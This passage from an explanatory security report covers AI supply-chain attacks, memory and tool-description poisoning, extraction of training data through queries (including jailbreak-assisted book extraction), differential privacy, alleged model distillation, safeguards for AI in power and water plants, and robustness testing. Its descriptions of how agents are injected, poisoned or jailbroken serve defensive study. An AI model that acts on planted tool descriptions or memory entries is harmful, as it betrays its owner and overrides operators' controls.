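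These measures did not prevent a second compromise. According to LiteLLM (2026), the project's own release system "built, signed and published" another malicious version on 21 October. It stole credentials and also installed tools for controlling the victim's computer remotely. LiteLLM withdrew the version and said attackers had defeated several independent security controls.

### What a signature proves

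To sign a file, a publisher computes its hash and combines the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The check does not show whether the file was safe when the publisher signed it.

The two LiteLLM attacks illustrate the difference. In March, the attackers bypassed the project's release system and uploaded their files directly to PyPI. Users could have rejected the files by requiring proof that they came from that system. In October, the release system itself produced the malicious version, so it carried a genuine signature. LiteLLM has since stopped storing a long-lived signing key, so there is no such key to steal, but this would not stop an attacker who controls the release system.

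A signature on a model has the same limits. It can show that the file a carmaker installed is the one its supplier released, which protects against tampering on a download site. But if the supplier trained the model on poisoned data, the backdoored model will still have a valid signature.

Provenance records cover more of the product's history. They list the data, code and computers used to make a model, ideally with a signature at each step. If a developer later discovers a backdoor, the records help to trace the poisoned examples and find other models trained on them. But the records have to be written honestly, and they are difficult to check. An outsider can often rebuild ordinary software from its source code and compare the result with the published file. Repeating a model's training may produce different parameters even if nobody has cheated, because training involves randomness.

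A bill of materials for AI is an inventory of a product's models, data sets and software libraries, with their versions and suppliers. It is mainly used to check quickly whether the product contains a particular component. Some developers received the malicious LiteLLM versions in March without having chosen LiteLLM, because another package, such as an agent framework, installed it. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the AI company Mistral's Python package. LiteLLM's maintainers knew that their software did not include the package, so they could tell users they were safe. Utilities can demand such inventories from their vendors, and some product-security laws require them for software.

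An inventory does not show whether a listed component is safe. An entry for a web crawl of 260 billion tokens would be accurate even if the crawl contained 250 poisoned documents. The inventory also goes out of date whenever a product automatically installs the newest version of a component.

### Tools and memories that change after the sale

An assistant's tool consists of code and a description in ordinary language, which the model reads to decide when and how to use the tool. The supplier, or someone who has taken over the supplier's account, can change either part after the owner has approved the tool. New code could copy any data that passes through the tool. A new description can work like prompt injection, and it may arrive through a channel that the assistant's software treats as trusted.

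The assistant's maker can store a hash of the approved version of a tool and ask the owner to approve the tool again if anything changes. This works for tools that run on the owner's device. If a tool runs on the supplier's server, the maker can check only its description, and the code can change without any visible sign.

An agent's stored memory can change in daily use without any supplier's involvement. Hu and colleagues cite earlier attacks that planted material in an agent's long-term memory or in the documents it searches. These attacks leave the model's parameters unchanged but resemble a backdoor, because the planted entry does nothing until a relevant subject comes up. For example, a note that a certain clinic is trustworthy affects the agent's answers only when the owner asks about doctors. The 31 companies that Microsoft caught planting recommendations relied on this mechanism.

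An assistant's memory is easier to clean than a trained model. Software can list the entries and delete one without affecting the rest, but nobody can reliably remove a single sentence that a model learned in training without affecting what else it learned. If each entry records where it came from, the maker can also remove everything the assistant saved from a hostile page. But that record is easily lost when the assistant summarises several sources in its own words, and a planted preference may look exactly like one the owner expressed.

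## Copying models and recovering private data by querying them

Someone can learn things an AI product's maker meant to keep private just by asking the product questions. They may be able to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, or get the model to repeat text it memorized. They can also train a rival model on its answers, which developers call distillation. These methods draw on what the model has learned, unlike hijacking an assistant, which leaks its owner's emails and files.

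### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference means working out whether a model was trained on a particular record. The answer can be sensitive even if the model never repeats the record. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) points out that if a model was trained on a hospital's data, learning that someone's record was used reveals that they were a patient there.

Training raises the probability that a model gives to the texts it trains on. An attacker can therefore guess that a text was in the training data if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. But a model also gives high probability to ordinary sentences it wasn't trained on. A simple method called Zlib corrects for this by checking how far a standard compression program can shrink the same text.

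*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, using OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data. The best methods, including Zlib, had an average AUC of 0.68, which means they would score a text from the training data higher than one from outside it 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other material. The methods need the probability the model assigns to each token, which chat products usually don't show.

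Some earlier results looked better because the tests were flawed. Several tests compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after 2023, and a classifier can often tell such groups apart without querying the model. Shi and colleagues matched their two groups by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality, and a classifier given only the texts then did no better than chance. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) used a stronger attack that requires training many comparison models, and its AUC also stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

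*Excess Separability* (2026) reports that a whole data set is much easier to detect than a single record because many weak signals add up. If the scores follow bell curves and the records are independent, averaging over 10 records raises the AUC from 0.68 to 0.93, and averaging over 25 raises it to 0.99. This helps a publisher find out whether a developer used its archive, but it also makes someone who has written hundreds of public posts easier to detect than someone who has written one.

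Fine-tuned models are a greater concern, because a hospital or a power company is more likely to adapt a ready-made model to its records than to train one from scratch. An attacker who has the original model can compare it with the fine-tuned one. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) used this comparison in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* and concluded that fine-tuned models are substantially riskier than researchers had thought.

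### When a model repeats what it has read

A model has memorized a text if its parameters encode that text in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. A short match is weak evidence of memorization, because a fluent model can produce a common phrase without having memorized it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. The model produced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of passages from its training data, but also for about 1.8% of comparable passages it had never seen, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were false positives. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, according to Cooper's *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026).

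Some commercial models have far exceeded that minimum. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to jailbreak Claude and GPT-4.1, but not Gemini or Grok. The novel was a favourable target because they mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorized heavily. Even so, most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text.

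Ahmed and colleagues ran these tests in August and September 2025, so the percentages describe models that are now several generations old. They gave the developers 90 days' notice, and their method still worked on some of the systems afterwards. Models trained to chat seldom repeat training text in the standard tests, but Cooper notes that jailbreaks and fine-tuning can make them do so. A good result on a standard test therefore doesn't prove that a model hasn't memorized the text.

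Recovering personal details from a model can do more harm than recovering the text of a novel. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports leakage rates of 100% for birthdays, 58% for email addresses and 54% for home addresses when Llama 3.2, an open model from 2024, was asked about 28 public figures. The rates for email and home addresses may be too high, because they count answers that the model gave consistently, and a model can consistently repeat a wrong address. The rates for private individuals are probably lower, since fewer web pages mention them.

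Ha and colleagues also propose a way to protect a private detail when someone asks the developer to do so. The developer fine-tunes the model on about ten examples that contain a plausible false value, such as an invented birthday. This worked on seven models and withstood the attacks Ha and colleagues tried, including attempts to retrain the model. The developer has to verify each request, because the same method could plant a false fact about anyone. The method protects only people who find out about a leak and ask.

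### A limit that covers every record

Differential privacy protects every record from the start by limiting how much any one of them can change the trained model. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard definition, which requires that

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Here *M* is the training procedure, which involves random choices. *D* and *D′* are any two data sets that differ in one record, and *S* is any set of models that training might produce. A smaller *ε* means stronger protection. *δ* allows for a small departure from the limit, and developers try to make it negligible.

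Suppose *ε* is 2, *δ* is negligible, and an observer thinks it equally likely that a hospital did or didn't use Anna's record. Whatever the observer learns from the model can be at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely if the hospital used the record as if it didn't. The odds can therefore rise from 1:1 to at most 7.4:1, which is a probability of

$$\frac{e^{2}}{1+e^{2}}\approx 0.88$$

The table shows the highest confidence the observer could reach for other values of *ε*, and for an observer who starts out thinking there is only a 1% chance.

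| *ε* | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks usually fall well short of them. The limits hold however many questions the observer asks, and even if the observer has the model's parameters, because no further calculation on a trained model can weaken the guarantee. But the guarantee doesn't cover what a model learns from other people's data. If it learns from other patients that a drug causes headaches, anyone who knows that Anna takes the drug can infer that she may get headaches.

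### How noise enters the training

To train a model this way, developers change how it learns from each batch of examples:

1. The program picks a batch of records at random.
2. For each record separately, it calculates the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the record would change each parameter.
3. If a gradient's overall length exceeds a fixed limit *C*, the program scales it down to that length. No single record can then have more than a limited effect.
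4. It adds up the gradients, then adds random noise to each number in the total. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σC*.
5. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the parameters.

The noise hides what remains of any one record's influence. Patterns that many records share survive because their gradients point the same way and add up, while the noise stays the same. Developers therefore use very large batches. A pattern that appears in only a few records may be lost in the noise, whether it is a patient's diagnosis or a useful but obscure fact.

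### What VaultGemma protects, and at what cost

In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that it trained from scratch with differential privacy. Training used about 518,000 text sequences per batch and a *σ* of about 0.61. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an *ε* of at most 2 and a *δ* of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the 88% limit applies.

The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, not a person or even a whole document. If someone's address appears in two sequences, *ε* for the pair doubles to 4, and the limit rises from 88% to 98%. Google included some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. For seven copies, *ε* is 14, and the limit is too close to 100% to be useful.

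In practice, the model seems to do better than this worst case. Google prompted it with the beginnings of about a million training samples and found no memorization. Every other Gemma model in the comparison had memorized some text, although the newer ones had memorized less.

Ability drops substantially. The table shows scores for answering school science questions (ARC-Easy), choosing the right ending for a passage (HellaSwag) and recalling general knowledge (TriviaQA).

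| Model | Differential privacy | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | Yes | 51.8% | 39.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | No | 71.3% | 61.0% | 39.8% |
| GPT-2 1.5B (2019) | No | 51.1% | 47.9% | 6.0% |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's newer design and training methods. But the gap is largest in general knowledge, as one would expect from a method that hides rare details.

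A model trained this way may also make up more of what it says. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an older open model, on Wikipedia articles that included recent AI topics. When it wrote about those topics, an automatic checker judged 37.7% of its claims correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with an *ε* of 16 and 31.6% with an *ε* of 8. The original model, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9%. An *ε* of 8 formally guarantees very little privacy, yet fine-tuning with it brought no improvement on this test. The loss of accuracy from private training was smaller for science articles.

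Ha and colleagues think developers of mainstream models are unlikely to adopt differential privacy in the foreseeable future. Differential privacy makes more sense for a small model that is trained on sensitive records and doesn't need much general knowledge. Developers can also limit it to fine-tuning, but that leaves everything the model learned earlier unprotected.

### Training a copy on a model's answers

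In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model, the "teacher", and trains a "student" model on its answers. The student doesn't receive the teacher's parameters, but it can learn selected skills at much lower cost. Developers commonly distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Distillation becomes a security issue when someone copies a competitor's model without permission. An attacker can also use a copy to prepare adversarial examples in private.

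Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can take only a few thousand answers. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes this project and many others, and adds that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do.

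American agencies say that Chinese companies now do this on a far larger scale. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly copied recent models too, with Moonshot using Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and Z.AI using GPT-5.5.

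Chinese officials had already answered this charge in July talks with the US Commerce Department. According to a US official cited by AsiaOne, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. After the advisory, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

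The officials are right about the technique, which the advisory itself calls legitimate and useful. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to train competitors. The American complaint is stronger on how the companies got access, allegedly through fraudulent accounts and middlemen who hid where requests came from. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American developers are in an awkward position to complain about copying, since they face lawsuits from authors and artists over their own training data.

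Sources also disagree about how much the copying has helped. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

### Why copying is hard to stop

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make. At 100 requests a day, one account would need 27 years to make a million requests, but 1,000 accounts would need ten days. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* that the companies in the advisory allegedly pooled premium accounts for this reason. Even a single account could collect 5,000 answers in 50 days without breaking the limit.

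Makers can check who opens an account, where they are and how they pay. Resellers known as "transfer stations" get around these checks by passing on requests from customers the maker would have refused. Stricter checks would also turn away some honest customers. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that AI companies have had mixed success detecting misuse and have to balance prevention against easy access.

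The agencies also recommend that makers watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person would generate. They want companies and cloud providers to share what they find, because a campaign may spread its requests over several of them and each may see only a small part of it.

The agencies' most contentious advice is to subtly alter a model's answers when its maker suspects distillation, so that the student model learns from worse material. The Next Web objects that a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it. That would be a serious safety problem in a product that gives advice on medicines or electrical repairs.

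None of these defences comes with a guarantee like that of differential privacy. A model can hide one person's record and remain useful because its usefulness barely depends on that record. Someone copying a model wants its general behaviour, which is also what customers pay for. Answers that are useful to customers can also be used to train a copy, so a maker could rule out copying only by giving so few or such poor answers that the product would be useless. Differential privacy doesn't prevent copying, because it is designed to preserve the general patterns that the copy needs to learn.

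Better detection could still slow copying. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Blocking access would make it harder for a copier to keep up with new models, but it would not remove anything a distilled model has already learned.

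## Safe use of AI in power, water and industrial control

In a power station or waterworks, a bad decision by an AI system could damage machinery or leave a town without safe water. The computers that monitor and control equipment such as pumps, turbines and breakers are called operational technology (OT). Plants have used statistical models and simple automation in OT for many years, and are now adding machine learning and language models. Engineers can limit the danger by not giving these models direct control of equipment and by keeping conventional controls that work without them.

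### Where AI sits in a plant

The Purdue model arranges a plant's computers in levels, from the equipment up to the company's offices. The table follows CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US agency wrote with the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) and seven other agencies.

| Level | What it contains | Example of AI use |
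|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors and other devices that touch the physical process | Readings from these devices train the models |
| 1 | Controllers for one machine or process, such as programmable logic controllers (PLCs) | A small, ready-trained model detects anomalies or balances loads |
| 2 | Screens and software for supervising one process | A model warns operators of early signs of equipment trouble |
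| 3 | Systems for the whole site, including the historian, a database of past readings | A model predicts when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5 | Business and company networks | Language models and agents help to plan work and analyse exported data |

In a waterworks, for example, a PLC at level 1 might read the water level in a tank many times a minute and switch a pump on or off. An operator watches the tank on a level 2 screen, the historian at level 3 stores the readings, and office staff at level 4 use them to plan next year's repairs. An error at level 1 affects the pump immediately, while a person normally has a chance to catch an error at level 4 before it affects any equipment.

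Small predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. This separation is becoming less reliable because suppliers now build AI into control devices, and some of those devices need an internet connection to work.

### Why plants are slow to change

A power station or waterworks may have few chances to stop and install security updates. If a plant shuts down for maintenance every six months, a flaw found just after one shutdown may remain until the next. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describe this and other constraints in an August 2026 review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure.

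Testing is difficult because nobody can create a real emergency in a working plant to see how a model performs. CISA recommends starting with simple tests away from the plant, then using more realistic systems with real hardware, and only then testing in production. An operator would have to repeat much of this testing after retraining a model, so a defence that needs frequent retraining is expensive to maintain.

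Many controllers are also old and may lack the computing power to run a model or a modern attack detector, and their data may not follow any standard format. For systems that must respond within half a second, a study cited in the CSIRO review recommends using fast, fixed rules for most cases and sending only selected ones to a language model. A model that takes three seconds to answer is too slow for such a system, even if its answers are always right. Security checks add to the delay, and a false alarm from one can shut down a plant, which costs far more than wrongly blocking a web page.

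### Sending data out without letting anyone in

An AI system in the business network needs readings from the plant. Its developer could give it an account on the control network so that it can fetch them, but anyone who hijacked the AI system could then use that account too. CISA prefers a "push-based" design, in which the control network sends data out and the AI system has no standing access inward. A maintenance system built this way might work as follows:

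1. Sensors and controllers send their readings to the historian.
2. A program inside the control network copies only the necessary readings to a staging area and logs the transfer.
3. A one-way link passes the copy to the business network.
4. The AI system analyses the copy and recommends maintenance.
5. An engineer reviews the recommendation through the plant's normal procedure for changes.

Some one-way links enforce the direction physically, with a light transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other. An attacker with full control of the AI system still could not send a command back through such a link. Like the software rules in CaMeL, this protection doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

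A one-way link blocks hostile commands, but bad advice can still reach the plant because a person carries the AI system's recommendations there. The link also does not protect the data that leaves the plant. CISA warns that network diagrams and control logic remain valuable to attackers for a long time, and that a model trained on temporary readings may retain information from them. A plant should therefore export as little data as the task allows.

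### A person in the loop and a way back

CISA distinguishes passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences control. It advises operators to limit active AI that runs without a person in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI changes the control logic itself, operators can require a person's approval whenever a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold or conflicts with another sensor's.

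People are an imperfect safeguard, and in Anthropic's test they missed most of the disguised dangerous commands. Plant operators have different training and more at stake, but they can also get used to approving recommendations that are nearly always right, and they may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. The agencies recommend training operators to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading, a separate temperature sensor, or the sound of the machine.

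A failsafe returns a process to a safe state when a component fails or misbehaves. The guidance calls for one that returns any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual operation. One simple design runs a conventional controller alongside the AI:

$$u=\begin{cases}u_{\text{AI}} & \text{if } |u_{\text{AI}}-u_0|\le\Delta\\[2pt] u_0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *u* is the setting the equipment receives, *u*₀ is the conventional controller's setting, *u*_AI is the AI's setting, and *Δ* is the largest difference the engineers allow. If the conventional controller sets a pump to 60% of full speed and *Δ* is 5 percentage points, the AI can set any speed from 55% to 65%. If the AI outputs 90%, or stops responding, the pump runs at 60%.

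This limits the effect of any attack on the AI, including unforeseen ones. But it assumes that the conventional controller is sound and receives accurate readings. The plant also needs limits on results such as the water level in a tank, because small permitted changes can add up. A very small *Δ* prevents nearly all harm from the AI but also removes nearly all of its benefit.

Each industry has to define its own safe states, because switching equipment off is not always safe. Stopping a water pump, for example, may protect the pump but leave a hospital without water. CISA tells operators to add AI failures to their existing emergency procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI system. Switching to manual control may fail if nobody has practised it.

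### Why language models should not make safety decisions

CISA and other agencies say that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. A typical safety decision is whether to shut down a boiler when its pressure rises too high. Their main reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible but false information. Elsewhere they note that developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different answers, and that it is hard to trace how a model reached a decision.

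The statement doesn't rule out using a language model to summarise a manual or draft a maintenance schedule. It also doesn't rule out some uses of machine learning near equipment, such as the small predictive models the guidance lists, which run in controllers and help keep a process in a known safe state.

Models have improved considerably since December 2025, so the objection that they invent answers is probably weaker now. Producing enough evidence of reliability is a harder problem. Suppose a plant's shutdown system is allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 emergencies. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need to run it through about 3,000 independent, realistic emergencies without a single failure. If the supplier then changed the model, the old results might no longer apply.

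An attacker makes the requirement even harder to meet. Even Claude Opus 5's 0.2% failure rate on single attempts in Gray Swan's benchmark is twice the rate allowed at this plant. A pressure switch that closes a valve at a fixed limit can also fail, but engineers can analyse its few parts, and it cannot read a planted instruction.

People also make mistakes in emergencies, and a language model might sometimes give better advice than a tired operator. This supports considering a model as an adviser, but only weakly supports letting it decide on a shutdown, because a conventional safety system can make that decision independently of both the model and the operator.

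### The generator example, with an attacker added

The CISA guidance describes a fictional organisation that wants AI to predict the failure of an industrial generator 30 days in advance. The system would learn from past sensor readings and maintenance records. The organisation hopes to reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and to improve overall equipment effectiveness by 10%. It requires protection for the collected data, a log of every access or change, and few false alarms. Data collection may use at most 80% of the network's bandwidth.

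The example lists only the risk that the organisation might replace equipment too early. A missed failure could cost much more. The example also leaves out tampering, but other parts of the guidance contain suitable safeguards, such as giving a maintenance model read-only access to exported data. A tampered model then cannot operate the generator, although it can still mislead the people who maintain it.

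| What goes wrong | Possible result | Safeguard that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes readings on their way to the model | A false warning or a missed fault | Protection of data in transit, and a log of changes |
| A sensor reports false values | A false warning or a missed fault | A separate sensor, or a technician's own measurements |
| An altered model gives false warnings | An unnecessary shutdown | A statistical check on predictions, then an inspection |
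| An altered model hides real wear | The generator runs until it fails | Separate vibration and temperature alarms, and tests on readings from past failures |
| The model stops working | No predictions | A return to the fixed maintenance schedule |

Protecting data in transit doesn't stop a false reading that originates at the sensor, because the network delivers it unchanged. To detect one, a plant needs a second source of evidence, preferably one that doesn't share the first sensor's network connection, because an intruder on a shared connection may be able to change both.

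The statistical check can also miss tampering. Suppose the model normally predicts that a healthy generator can run for about 200 more days, with a standard deviation of 10 days. A common rule flags any prediction more than three standard deviations from the average, here below 170 or above 230. A sudden prediction of 25 days would prompt an inspection, whether the cause was tampering or a real fault. But an altered model that always predicts 200 days would never trigger the rule, even while a bearing wore out. Only evidence from outside the model, such as a vibration alarm, would reveal the problem.

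Too many false alarms would undermine the inspections. If a company has 50 generators and each fails once every five years, it can expect 10 failures a year. A model that assesses every generator daily makes 18,250 assessments a year. If 1% of these were false alarms, staff would receive about 180 false warnings a year and might start to ignore the real ones. Limiting false warnings to 10 a year would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%. The agencies therefore advise operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

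### What suppliers should disclose

Operators can apply these safeguards only to AI they know about. CISA advises them to negotiate contracts that require suppliers to describe every AI feature, provide a software bill of materials, and state where the models run. Operators should also ask whether a product works without a constant internet connection and whether the supplier will train models on the plant's data. Operators should control when AI features are on or off.

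Under the guidance, AI suppliers should also tell customers if they find signs that a model can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This goes beyond the usual reporting of software vulnerabilities, but the guidance is voluntary. A large power company may be able to insist on these terms, but a small water utility probably has to accept the supplier's standard contract unless the law entitles it to more disclosure.

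### What operators need from researchers

The CSIRO researchers screened 250 sources, kept 226, and concluded that much AI security research assumes conditions that plant operators don't have. Experiments are often repeatable and run away from live equipment, on models that researchers can inspect and systems with clear boundaries. Operators have to keep their plants running, see only part of what is happening, and depend on models that suppliers control. For example, adversarial training requires access to a model's parameters, which an operator who rents the model may never get.

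The CSIRO review proposes five criteria for judging whether a defence would be useful in practice.

| Criterion | What researchers often measure or propose | What operators need |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to containment | A detector's accuracy and running time | A short time until the danger is under control |
| Explainability | Which parts of the input influenced the answer | Help in deciding whether to trust the AI, override it or switch to a fallback |
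| Adversarial robustness | How one model resists one kind of attack | Safety when several attacks and operating problems coincide |
| Supply-chain protection | Signatures, inventories and records of origin | These records, plus tests of behaviour and a quick way to restore an earlier version |
| Incident response | Monitoring, logs and general security procedures | A plan to isolate the model, preserve evidence and keep the service running |

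The first criterion changes which improvements look worthwhile. The total time to containment is roughly

$$T=t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{confirm}}+t_{\text{approve}}+t_{\text{act}}$$

Suppose a detector takes 10 seconds, an operator needs 4 minutes to confirm the alarm, a supervisor takes 5 minutes to approve a response, and carrying it out takes 1 minute. A detector ten times faster would shorten the total by only 1.5%. Giving the operator advance permission to switch to the conventional controller would cut the total by almost half.

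These criteria are useful questions, but they have no pass marks, such as a maximum containment time for a water pump. The CSIRO researchers say the criteria are not a complete compliance framework. The evidence is also uneven, as the researchers assigned 157 sources to new attack and defence capabilities but only 23 to the spread of failures between systems. These numbers reflect what people have written about and don't measure how often such failures happen.

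The CSIRO review illustrates its argument with a hypothetical scenario in which an electricity transmission company uses a supplier's AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and advise operators. The assistant searches manuals, incident records, notes about the grid and suppliers' advisories. An attacker compromises one of these sources, or a model update, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. An operator short of time accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools then reuse the false information, which delays the recovery.

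A one-way data link would not prevent this, because the operator carries out the bad advice. Three other measures could help even if the model does not recognise the attack. The company could check the recommendation against an independent copy of the approved procedure, and conventional protection on the grid could block an unsafe action. The assistant could also show the source and date of each document it relied on, which would help an operator notice a recent, unexplained change.

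### Real attacks, tests and invented scenarios

Attackers disrupted infrastructure in 2026, but the public reports describe attacks on ordinary controllers. On 22 July, CISA (2026) updated its April warning that Iran-affiliated attackers were targeting programmable logic controllers (PLCs). By the end of the month, an attack had knocked out controllers at more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, according to *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation.

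CISA later said that attackers had targeted more than 100 water systems in July. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports that passwords were changed and network addresses reassigned, and that it is uncertain who was responsible. The disruption seems to have been limited, although attackers affected water pressure in some towns, according to Sabin's *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026). The same article cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant without affecting the wider power supply. The type of plant and the devices involved remain unknown.

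On 19 August, NSA (2026) described a threat to Siemens S7 controllers in which attackers were using AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. According to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, the activity was mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destruction. Experts told Sabin that AI mostly reduces the time and expertise attackers need to exploit existing weaknesses. An attacker who once had to buy a controller or study its manuals can now get help from a model.

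Tests provide similar evidence. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported that Claude could help attackers develop strategies against a type of PLC that water utilities use. In October, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported on further research into these abilities. The table groups the evidence by type and by the role of AI.

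| Case | Type of evidence | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on US water systems, July 2026 | Documented incidents | No reported attack on an AI model |
| Scripts aimed at Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Official warning of real activity | Attackers used AI to write the scripts |
| Shutdown of a British power plant | Press report | Unknown |
| Work on industrial devices, September 2026 | Test | AI helped to plan attacks |
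| Manipulated grid assistant | Invented scenario | The AI is the target |

The invented case involves an attack on a plant's own AI, but none of the real incidents described here is known to have involved one. Public cases of such attacks are extremely rare, so claims about how one would unfold rest on simulations, attacks against other AI products, and engineering judgement.

The lack of cases is somewhat reassuring, but it may partly reflect how few plants let AI control equipment. Attackers also have easier targets as long as controllers remain exposed to the internet. If a plant doesn't log its model's inputs and outputs, its operators may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary error, so some cases could go unnoticed.

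For most water utilities, taking exposed controllers off the internet is probably more urgent than hardening a model against adversarial examples. Buying a new AI feature that needs a permanent connection to its supplier may reopen the kind of route that attackers used in July.

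## How robustness is tested and flaws are repaired

People who buy an AI product, whether for a kitchen or a waterworks, usually depend on tests that someone else ran. The testers may have used weak attacks or the wrong measure of success. When they find a weakness in a model, its maker can't fix it the way a programmer fixes a faulty line of code.

### What testers have to settle first

Suppose the maker of the hypothetical kitchen assistant wants to know whether a stranger's email could make it unlock the front door. Before anyone writes an attack, the testers need to agree on five things:

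1. The threat model: the attacker can email the owner and knows how the assistant's defences work, but can't alter the model or the speaker.
2. The attacker's budget: 200 emails per scenario, with a look at the assistant's response after each one.
3. The scenarios: everyday requests that lead the assistant to read the email, such as a request to summarise the inbox. The developers must not have trained the model on them.
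4. The success criterion: the lock receives an unlock command that the owner did not ask for.
5. The ordinary-use baseline: the share of the same requests that the assistant completes when nobody attacks it.

A simple program can check the lock's log, but judging whether text is harmful is much harder, and testers often use another language model as the judge. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this goes wrong. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack that fools the assistant may also fool the judge. And if a defence filters answers with the same model that judges them, it will get a perfect score, because it blocks every answer the judge would have counted as a successful attack.

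Testers also have to decide which attack attempts to count. In a browser test of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic counted only the injections that the model viewed. Otherwise, a model too unskilled to reach the page containing the injection would have looked robust.

An assistant that refuses every request can't be hijacked, so tests also need a baseline for how well it works when it isn't under attack. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how many tasks an agent completes with and without an attack. The baseline can also change the verdict on a defence. When Anthropic updated its browser safeguards for Opus 4.6, attackers succeeded in 3 of 389 scenarios, up from 1. But the new safeguards raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use, which probably matters more to customers than the two extra scenarios.

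### Fixed lists, automated attackers and people

Testers can get their attacks from four main sources.

| Source of attacks | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Cheap and repeatable, so good for comparing two versions of a model | The attacks never change in response to the defence |
| Automated attacker | Can make thousands of attempts and learn from each | Tends to repeat whatever has worked |
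| Human red team | Finds approaches that programs miss | Expensive, and depends on who takes part |
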